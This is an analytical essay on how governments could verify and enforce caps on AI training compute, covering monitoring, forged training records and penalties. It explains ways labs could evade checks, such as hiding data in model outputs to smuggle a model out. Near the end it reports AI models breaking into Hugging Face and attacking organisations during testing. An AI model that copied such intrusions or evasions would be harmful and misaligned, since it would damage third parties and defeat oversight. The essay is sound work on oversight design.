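The most serious objection to interconnect limits is that a growing part of training looks like inference. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at problems, which separate groups of chips can do with little traffic between them. A lab could therefore use a monitored site to generate the attempts and a secret site with far fewer chips to update the model.

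*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer with 95% of its chips monitored and 5% hidden, and concludes that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective against it. The 5% is an assumption, which the essay supports with the median error of 15% in past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads. Five percent of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies is about 0.3% of the world's stock, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for a covert Chinese project.

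It is less clear whether the hidden chips could keep up. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so by a simple count of operations, a hidden site with 5% of the chips could learn from fewer than 2% of the tokens that the other 95% generate. The essay says that a lab can discard most attempts because many teach a model little. But it also cites an experiment in which results began to suffer once the lab kept only one attempt in sixteen, or about 6%. The count probably overstates the difficulty, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate text. The hidden site might be able to use several times as many attempts as the count suggests.

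The network limit would also slow the return of the updated model to the monitored site. At 1 megabyte per second, sending a model with 671 billion parameters at one byte each would take about eight days. In ordinary reinforcement learning, labs replace the model that generates the attempts every few minutes. The essay argues that longer delays need not do much harm and that developers could find ways to send less data. Each part of this argument has some experimental support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning and list it as a question for further research.

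Even if the objection is right, the evader needs a strong model to start from, and an interconnect limit would still obstruct the long pre-training run that produces one. This helps less than it would have a few years ago, because labs already have many such models and anyone can download some of them. A verifier could therefore prevent new large pre-training runs while labs kept improving the models they had.

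Network limits have the same weakness when labs train on synthetic data. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that interconnect limits might not slow training much if most of its cost shifted to generating text for models to learn from. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the effect of additional inference on governance depends on whether labs use it to serve customers or to train models. A network limit, like a power meter, can't show which of these a site's outputs were used for.

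*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three remedies, any one of which should make training with today's methods impractical. Verifiers could establish that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory at a monitored site. They could have the operator erase the chips' memory every few minutes, which would remove a secretly updated model before it was complete. Or they could re-run samples of the site's output accurately enough that less than 0.01% of its traffic could carry undeclared work. Existing prototypes for re-running samples allowed about 1%, which is 100 times that limit.

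The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such measures, and that governments could use that time to develop more robust security inside the chips. It originally called the feasibility of all three measures an open question. In a later edit, its author judged that governments could develop such measures at short notice, and that accounting for memory and re-running outputs were probably workable. Frequent erasure looks harder because more than 99.99% of a rack's memory would have to be empty. The essay also warns that AI systems might find new training methods much faster than people could, which might leave governments very little time.

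### Whether monitored sites should only run inference

An interconnect limit suits a rule that monitored data centres may run models but not train them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends this approach. The plan would remove the fast network between racks and restrict the speed of the remaining connections. Verifiers would also have operators erase memory periodically, record network traffic and re-run samples of the declared inference.

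The main advantage of an inference-only rule is that it is simpler to verify than an ordinary cap. Any large training run at a monitored site is a violation, so the verifier does not have to work out how much computation each model has received, perhaps over several years and at several sites. The verifier can also learn much of what it needs without seeing the operator's code.

Such a rule might also be ready sooner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install a simple software version in a couple of person-weeks, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says secure bandwidth limiters are possible with a year's notice. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends first demonstrating equipment that records network traffic by using it for inference-only verification. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI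 compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Such an audit could reveal some forbidden training, but only after the developer had the model.

Getting verification tools early matters because the alternative may be to switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. Verification would let them reopen. David isn't an expert in the field, but the economic argument is strong, because a government would give up less by signing a treaty that let its data centres keep serving existing models.

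An inference-only rule forbids work that a cap would allow, such as training small research models and making modest updates to existing ones. A developer might also need to retrain a model to correct a dangerous fault. If every monitored site could only run inference, this work would have to stop or move to small, unmonitored clusters.

A treaty could instead designate a few sites for permitted training and restrict the rest to inference. Under a 10^24 cap, a hundred month-long runs at the limit would need fewer than 100,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the world's stock. Inspectors could then concentrate on the training sites, although a single large group of chips at an inference-only site could still be enough to exceed a cap that low.

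Under a 10^27 cap, the inference-only sites would be easier to secure, but the training sites would be much larger. A run at the cap would need almost a million H100s to finish in a month, with fast connections between them. Interconnect limits would therefore not cover the sites best equipped to exceed the cap. A verifier would have to measure training at those sites directly, so concentrating research on inference-only tools could leave the verifier without the methods it most needed.

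Amodo favours developing several verification options over a single plan, an approach it calls "radical optionality". Its examples of claims worth verifying include that chips are only running inference, that they are running a particular approved model, and that training follows agreed code and data. The firm says companies and governments need to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim. A government that hasn't yet chosen between a cap and a complete halt to training has good reason to fund tools for verifying both inference-only use and training, even if the inference-only tools are ready first.

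## Checking what a declared run did

At a site that is allowed to train models, inspectors must check whether the lab's account of each run is true. If the model, the data and the number of training steps were what the lab says, inspectors can work out the total computation with simple arithmetic. But the lab won't want to hand over its model, data or methods, least of all to inspectors from a rival state.

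Regulators could begin by checking whether the lab's own figures agree. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates of a run's compute, one from the chips and hours used and one from the parameters and tokens. The regulator could work out a third from the electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check would catch careless under-reporting, but not a lab that invents consistent figures, because all the figures come from the lab.

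They also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. A model that scores far too well for its declared compute would deserve a closer look, although a lab with a better training method would raise the same suspicion. Billing records from a cloud provider are more independent, unless the provider and the lab belong to the same company. The EU has the further problem that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

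### Shavit's design

A stronger check would tie the lab's records to what its chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to do this, which a lot of later work builds on.

Each chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. The lab keeps this snapshot, while the firmware computes a hash of it, a short code derived from the data, and stores the hash where the lab can't alter it. Nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash, so the lab can't later substitute a different snapshot. The hash doesn't reveal what the snapshot contains.

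Meanwhile, the lab keeps a record of the run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at intervals. At this stage the inspector gets only hashes of these files.

The inspector then picks chips at random from a register, confirms that each is present and shows no signs of tampering, and reads its stored hashes. For every hash, the lab has to produce a training record that leads to the hashed snapshot. The lab loads the record into a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there confirms that the files match the lab's earlier hashes. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one on the recorded data, and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint. Repeating a whole run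 would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector checks only a few stretches. If those match the record, the software can calculate the run's total compute and show the inspector only whether it is below the cap.

A lab could try to evade the cap by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random numbers that a known procedure generates from a short seed, so that an inspector can check where the numbers came from. A lab that wanted to continue training an existing model would have to attach the record of its earlier training, so the earlier compute would still count.

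Snapshots from before a run passes the cap look the same whether or not the lab later stops, so they can't show a violation. A snapshot from just above the cap is unlikely, so Shavit's method would reliably detect only runs that reach twice the cap. Inspectors can compensate by setting the method's cap at half the real one.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. With ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. By proportion, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors, a large but not unreasonable number.

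The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Nearly every relevant chip would need firmware that takes the snapshots and resists tampering, and Erben and colleagues say the technology for this isn't available yet. Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt some chips, because in 2023 there was no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. The power-based classifiers of 2026 may reduce the number of exemptions.

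### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of a site's chip-time goes to undeclared training, and an inspector checks n randomly chosen pieces of chip-time. Each check misses the training with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, and

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection if f is 1%, and 29 are enough if f is 10%. The size of the site matters only because the same run takes up a smaller share of a larger site. The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 H100s that runs for a year at 40% utilisation.

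| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of the year's chip-time | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| 10^25 | 0.8% | 370 |
| 10^26 | 8% | 36 |
| 10^27 | 80% | 2 |

Even the lowest cap requires only about ten checks a day, so sampling works much better than power meters for small runs. But if the run could be at any declared site in the world, the inspector must sample from about 200 times as many chips, which raises the number of checks from 3,700 to about 750,000.

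Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on small neural networks with up to 500,000 parameters. They simulated runs that were trained honestly in part and made up for the rest, and the checker re-ran ten random segments of each. When 10% of the run was fake, the formula predicted that at most 35% of these runs would pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. The 49% was mostly bad luck, since in 21 of the 22 runs that passed, none of the ten checks had landed on a fake segment. When 30% was fake, the prediction was 3% and the result was 2% to 4%. None passed when half the run was fake.

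The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which they aren't if the lab can predict them. Nguyen and colleagues describe an inspector with a fixed number of checks who reveals them stage by stage during the run. After the last check is revealed, the lab can safely fake the rest of the run. They suggest giving each segment a small, independent chance of being checked, so that the lab can't use earlier checks to predict later ones. The inspector also has to pick the segments at random after the lab has handed in its hashes.

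Inspectors also have to spread their checks over the whole site and period. Three hundred checks on one rack in one afternoon reveal little more than one would, because a hidden run is probably either on that rack all afternoon or not there. Chips that are exempt or in undeclared buildings can't be selected, however large n is. A lab might also claim that a selected chip has broken down, so inspectors have to investigate missing evidence as a possible violation. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

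The formula also assumes that checking undeclared work always exposes it. If false records pass half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks. If the lab can forge records that always pass, no number of checks is enough.

### Forged records

Shavit adapted the re-runs from a 2021 method called Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer proves a model is its own work by producing checkpoints that only the real trainer should have. Other researchers then found how to forge records that passed the test with less computation than honest training. An inspector enforcing a cap has an even harder problem, because the lab has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Shavit left the design of a provably secure method to future research.

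Monitoring the lab's other chips makes it harder to forge a record of the declared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that if inspectors have accounted for all other chip-time, the lab can use no more compute for the forgery than the declared run would have taken. If the lab used that compute for a forbidden run, it has little left for forging. This protection disappears if the lab has hidden chips elsewhere.

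Shavit also suggests that labs hand in hashes of their settings and data before training starts. Because the snapshots don't exist yet, a lab can't tailor a false record to them. But this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, because its data don't exist in advance.

Checking a lab's training statistics isn't a good substitute for re-running segments of the training. In the SciCheck experiment, the cheats copied statistics from the honest part of their own run and added a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors, and each rated a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their study also shows that a checker has to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the finished model. Otherwise a lab could submit good records from one run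 and the model from another. They didn't test forgers who design their records to survive re-running, so their results support the sampling formula but provide little evidence about skilled forgery.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar idea on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software computes a fingerprint of the model at every training step and re-runs a random 1% of the steps. On two chips, this made training at most 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. The software almost always detected swapped training data when enough was swapped to change the model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, and the software caught every meaningful alteration.

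Their system is less suitable for a treaty. The software runs on the trainer's own computers and is secure only if the trainer can't copy or modify a deliberately obscured program. This may be good enough for the public research leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, but a state could put far more effort into breaking it. Even a perfect certificate for one model wouldn't show that the lab hadn't trained another without one.

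### Results that differ between machines

An honest re-run may not match the record exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of chip split the same calculation differently. The small rounding differences that result can grow during training until two models have similar accuracy but give very different answers.

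Inspectors can allow for this by accepting results within some tolerance, but that can also let forgeries pass. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance as a fraction of the distance that the model's parameters moved during a segment. For their image-recognition network, it ranged from 5% to 84%. At the upper end, a fake segment that moved the parameters only a fifth of the way could pass. One fake run did pass because the tolerance was too loose to reject the segment that was checked, which was 70% genuine.

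*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to avoid the rounding differences. In every test, the method exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. An inspector would need to know which type of chip the lab used but wouldn't need to own one. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but a full re-run also has to reproduce the other steps, such as adding up corrections from thousands of chips. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact re-runs are hard with training software built for speed, and proposes accepting differences up to a measured limit instead.

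A lab could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had carried out each training step correctly, without revealing the model or the data. Inspectors might then not need to re-run anything. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proofs for individual steps can be combined into one certificate for a whole run. But the proofs are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1-405B. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs can work for the largest models too. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback until they mature, and plans for re-runs on isolated computers until then.

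### Showing that nothing else ran

A lab can prove that one run stayed below the cap and still break the cap with another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four co-authors, therefore separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the lab's account is true and that the work follows the rules. To rule out undeclared work, they have to show that the known data centres did none and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

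Once inspectors trust the record of declared work, they can easily check it against a cap on training compute by adding up the operations. Ruling out undeclared work at a known site is harder. It requires what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the lab lists all its jobs and inspectors check that together they account for the site's whole capacity.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the list can be incomplete, as long as it accounts for enough chip-hours to rule out a large training run. At the site in the table, inspectors could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP after accounting for a little over 20% of the year's chip-hours. They would need to account for 92% to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 99.92% for 10^24. Ordinary faults and idle time could easily exceed the remaining 0.08%, so under a low cap, inspectors would have to check the idle chips too.

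Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each intended to be sufficient by itself once fully developed. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could get round the technical layers until substantial research has been done, but that the other three could start with relatively little preparation. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not for catching a developer who slowly exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP with 40 chips.

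*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, suggests a way to do this without a full list of jobs. The lab would show that its site's work divides into separate compartments. The paper argues that inference naturally divides this way but frontier training can't. The method would suit an inference-only site better than one where some training is legal.

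### Fingerprinting the traffic

Secret computation is of limited use to a lab if it can't get the results out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the lab stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the lab has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Re-running the declared model there shows whether it gives the recorded answers to the recorded questions. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

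The device also has to block hidden messages. A sender can hide them in packet fields that it can fill in freely, or encode them in the timing of packets. The device would overwrite those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. As long as re-runs don't match exactly, the inspector has to accept small deviations, which the lab can use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At a site with 200,000 chips at full capacity, that adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

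Exact reproducibility would stop most of this leak, and it seems closer for inference than for training. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference can often already be repeated exactly if the type of chip, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek has also released software that makes its V4 model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. A treaty could require labs to use such software and to log the settings needed for a re-run.

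The design can't stop a lab from training a forbidden model and keeping it inside the site until its government leaves the agreement. Detecting this would also require recording the traffic between chips, which Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover separately. The device also does little to stop someone from smuggling data in, and it depends on physical inspections to rule out other connections, such as a hidden radio. Nobody has built the device yet, although other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at the speed of a typical data-centre link. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

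### Who controls the trusted machines

The cluster that does the re-runs would hold a lab's most valuable secrets, so the lab would fear theft if the inspecting government controlled it. The government would fear rigged results if the lab were in control. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise propose a data centre that both sides have verified, along with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. They think states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

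Building a cluster that both sides trust is hard because a chip may contain hidden flaws from its design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule these out against a highly capable adversary. With their traffic device, neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can watch the other's equipment. Simple glass components split the light in the optical cables, so the lab receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The inspector can use another splitter to check that the lab hasn't altered the hashes. The facility that does the re-runs still needs its own protection, which their design doesn't cover.

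The MIRI overview suggests keeping the parts that need the most trust very small. Powerful machines would do the re-runs, while separate, much simpler ones would compute hashes, compare results and control what information gets out. Software may be easier to agree on than hardware. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how different parties can inspect the code for such a check.

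The trusted cluster would also have to be fairly large. Re-running 1% of the training of Llama 3.1-405B would take 1,000 H100s about 11 days. Labs would have to store the checkpoints until the inspection, and each can take terabytes. Shavit argues that labs would comply much more readily if verification added 1% to the cost of training than if it added 20%, so inspectors may have to settle for fewer checks.

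### Auditing how a lab divides its compute

Two proposals from November 2026 could start sooner because they rely mainly on company records and auditors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety work and customers. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how this could work.

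Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would point to the code and data, and to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For an inference job, it would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. It would also include the conversation, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep it.

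The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements carry legal penalties, such as in financial reports. In their example, a company that isn't holding back spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. Under a slowdown, this falls to 20%, with 51% going to customers.

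Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company might misclassify its research or do it on outside compute that the audit doesn't cover. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. That figure comes from their analysis of possible attacks, not from a trial audit.

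If the figure means 6% of a company's total compute, it is small enough to check a cut from 66% to 20% but too large to enforce most caps on single runs. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and 6% of that is about 100,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Lifland would rather cap the compute a company uses for AI research than only delay its large training runs. If governments delay only the large runs, researchers can keep finding better methods through smaller experiments. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that a rival could steal, or that could produce a sudden jump in capability once a large run goes ahead. A cap on research compute slows those experiments too. It also avoids many disputes over what counts towards a single model, and a company gains nothing by splitting a run into smaller pieces.

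But the auditor has to judge what each job was for, which is harder than counting operations. Dean and Larsen say they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities research. A percentage limit also doesn't restrict the size of any one model. Ten per cent of OpenAI's 2025 compute could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, twice the highest proposed cap on a single run, and the allowance would grow as the company bought more chips. A government worried about a particular size of model would therefore need a cap on single runs as well.

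Lifland argues that audited disclosures would help enforce a single-run cap too, because auditors can't rule out a forbidden run without knowing what the rest of a company's chips are doing. Auditors could also pick random entries from the log and have the company reproduce them.

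## What happens when a breach is found

A cap can fail even if the monitoring works perfectly, because detecting a breach doesn't by itself stop the training run. After an alarm, a failed re-run or an employee's tip, inspectors have to confirm the breach, a government or court has to decide what to do, and the developer has to lose enough to deter others.

### Whether cheating pays

A lab that cares only about profit will obey a cap if

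chance of punishment × penalty > gain from cheating

A lab that breaks the cap gains the value of the forbidden model minus the cost of training it. The lab is less likely to be punished than detected, because inspectors must also prove the breach and a government must be willing to act. If detection, proof and government action each succeed half the time, a cheating lab is punished one time in eight.

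Existing AI laws give some idea of the penalties legislators have been willing to set. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which an amendment cut from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the violations as failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents and breaking the developer's own safety rules.

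If a cap had the same penalties, California's would hardly matter. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a secret split run would cost $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26. A $1 million fine would add about 3% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.03% to the cost of the larger one, even if the lab were certain to pay it. The European fine would matter more. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum would cost more on average than the hardware for the 10^25 run. But a new company with no sales would risk a fine of only €15 million, and might have no money left to pay it. An established lab could fund such a company to do the training, so regulators would need to find out who owned it.

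The value of a forbidden model is much harder to estimate than its cost. Suppose the 10^26 run costs $3.8 billion and produces a model worth twice that, for a gain of $3.8 billion. The table shows the smallest fine that would make cheating unprofitable.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the lab keeps the model | Fine needed if the lab loses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $38 billion | $30 billion |
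| 25% | $15 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 50% | $7.6 billion | Any fine |
| 90% | $4.2 billion | None |

A fine of 3% of annual sales would reach $7.6 billion only for a company with sales of about $250 billion. Taking away the model is far more effective, because the lab then loses its investment as well. Regulators can't be sure of destroying every copy, but they can forbid the company to sell access to the model, which removes much of the model's commercial value.

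The need for secrecy also reduces what a lab gains by breaking the cap. It can't openly sell a model that is obviously too good for its declared compute, although it could use the model for its own research or to trade on financial markets. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would introduce prison sentences, which could deter executives whose company could easily afford the fine.

### Finding a breach in time

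The International Atomic Energy Agency has long aimed to notice missing nuclear material before a state could turn it into a weapon, a standard called timely detection. Its goal is to detect a loss within about a month for separated plutonium, which is nearly ready to use, and within about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

To enforce a cap, the verifier has to find a breach before the model is finished, because nobody can prove afterward that every copy is gone. Inspectors can seize plutonium and weigh it, but a one-gigabit connection can copy a leading model in a little over two hours. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many chips and saves more along the way. Even tamper-proof logs of the training wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, because someone could reconstruct the model from physical signals that the chips give off,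 and a developer could do this to its own chips more easily than a thief could. Once a dangerous model exists, Barnett proposes that governments monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to move the model elsewhere. This may fail too, since someone could have moved a copy before the monitoring began.

Inspectors may need to stop a run well before it ends to keep a lab under the cap. If they stop a 10^25 FLOP run halfway, the lab still has a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times a cap of 10^24. At a steady pace over 30 days, the run would pass that cap after three days. Inspectors have more time if starting a large run without declaring it is already a violation, because they can act as soon as they find the run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold this run would pass in about 45 minutes.

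Governments rarely act that fast. The table compares some procedures and cases with a run of 30 days.

| Procedure or case | Time | Compared with a 30-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a suspected site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, after inspectors arrive in the country | Up to 4.5 days | 15% |
| Minimum time for a developer to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings | 21 days | 70% |
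| EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, from the start of the Commission's powers to 6 December 2026 | 18 weeks, with no formal proceedings yet | 4 runs |
| Super Micro chip-smuggling case, from the alleged start of the scheme to charges | About 29 months | 29 runs |

The EU inquiries concern security failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 2 August the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. It first used them later that month to demand information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report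 that the Commission's AI Office sent requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

In both cases the companies had admitted the basic facts. A lab accused of a secret training run would probably deny it, so the investigation could take longer. But the powers were new, and the Commission had no training run to stop. The episode is good evidence of how slowly an ordinary investigation moves, but weaker evidence of what the Commission could do in an emergency.

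*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can fine a developer. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The developer can ask to see the evidence and request more time. After a decision, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. A lab that finishes a secret run therefore risks a fine for years, but that risk can only deter the run, because the model will already exist by the time of any fine.

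Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the law. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market. It is less clear that the Commission could order a lab to stop training, and keeping a model off the market wouldn't prevent the lab from using it internally.

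A cap would need a similar power that clearly covered training. Inspectors could pause the suspect chips before examining the evidence. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing 9,600 chips for four and a half days would cost about $2 million, which a government could repay if the suspicion was wrong. Pausing a site with 100,000 chips for as long would cost about ten times as much and might cut off thousands of innocent customers, so inspectors would need stronger evidence or a way to pause only some of the chips.

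Governments can take AI systems offline. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. It is harder to confirm that a training run has stopped than that a public model is offline, which anyone can check. Inspectors have to see the chips and make sure that the lab hasn't moved its latest saved copy of the model to another site.

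The evader can choose how long the run takes but risks being caught either way. Rahman points out that a long run gives whistleblowers and investigators more time, while a fast one needs more chips, sites and money, which make it more visible. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 9,600 H100s for a month or only 400 for two years. The verifier would have a good chance of noticing the larger site but very little time to act before the run ended. Even a slow investigation of the smaller site could succeed, if something prompted it.

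### Punishing a company

Paying informers is one of the cheapest ways for a government to learn about a company's secret training run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. Rahman reports that this programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman would also offer them for reports of unauthorised training runs.

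An informer paid 10–30% of the fine would get at most $300,000 from a Californian fine of $1 million, which is poor compensation for a specialist who might never work in the industry again. The same share of a European fine of €600 million would be at least €60 million. A government that didn't want such large fines could pay fixed rewards out of public funds instead.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Those who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can obtain only court orders and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Accounts differ on whether the law protects contractors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes them, while the California Legislature's analysis lists an amendment that removed them. This matters for a cap because a developer with many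 small sites would probably use contractors to install and repair the machines.

Inspectors who work inside the labs could find a breach sooner than investigators who wait for a tip. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is also modelled on the supervision of banks and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who could question employees and examine the hardware. That is plausible for a lab's own data centres, but resident inspectors wouldn't see chips the lab had rented abroad or put in a warehouse.

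Auditors could look for those chips in the company's accounts. The split run that matches Llama 3.1-405B's compute would cost $441 million, and Rahman thinks purchases on that scale are easy to detect when a private company makes them in a market economy. But the hardware for a 10^24 run would cost $1.6 million, and a large lab could spend that much on equipment without anyone asking questions.

Legal liability, under which victims sue for the harm a model causes, is a weak way to enforce a cap. A run can break the cap without harming anyone, so there may be nobody with grounds to sue. If a model caused a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. Liability would still give insurers and investors a reason to ask about undeclared training, which might help inspectors a little.

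A lab might also move abroad. The EU can base a fine on a foreign company's worldwide turnover, but it can easily collect only from companies that do business in Europe, so a fine is little threat to a lab that keeps its model in-house and sells nothing there. The lab could move 40 chips for a small run in a van, but 40,000 chips for a large run would need a site with at least 40 megawatts of power. It could instead rent chips in its new country. A domestic cap therefore needs agreements with the countries that have many chips, or controls on remote access to those chips.

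Before a government can respond to a breach, it has to establish that its law covers the conduct. The AI Act exempts research, which may include the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other systems. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. If a cap kept the exemption, a lab accused of breaking it would argue that its training run was research, which is easy to claim because training takes place before release.

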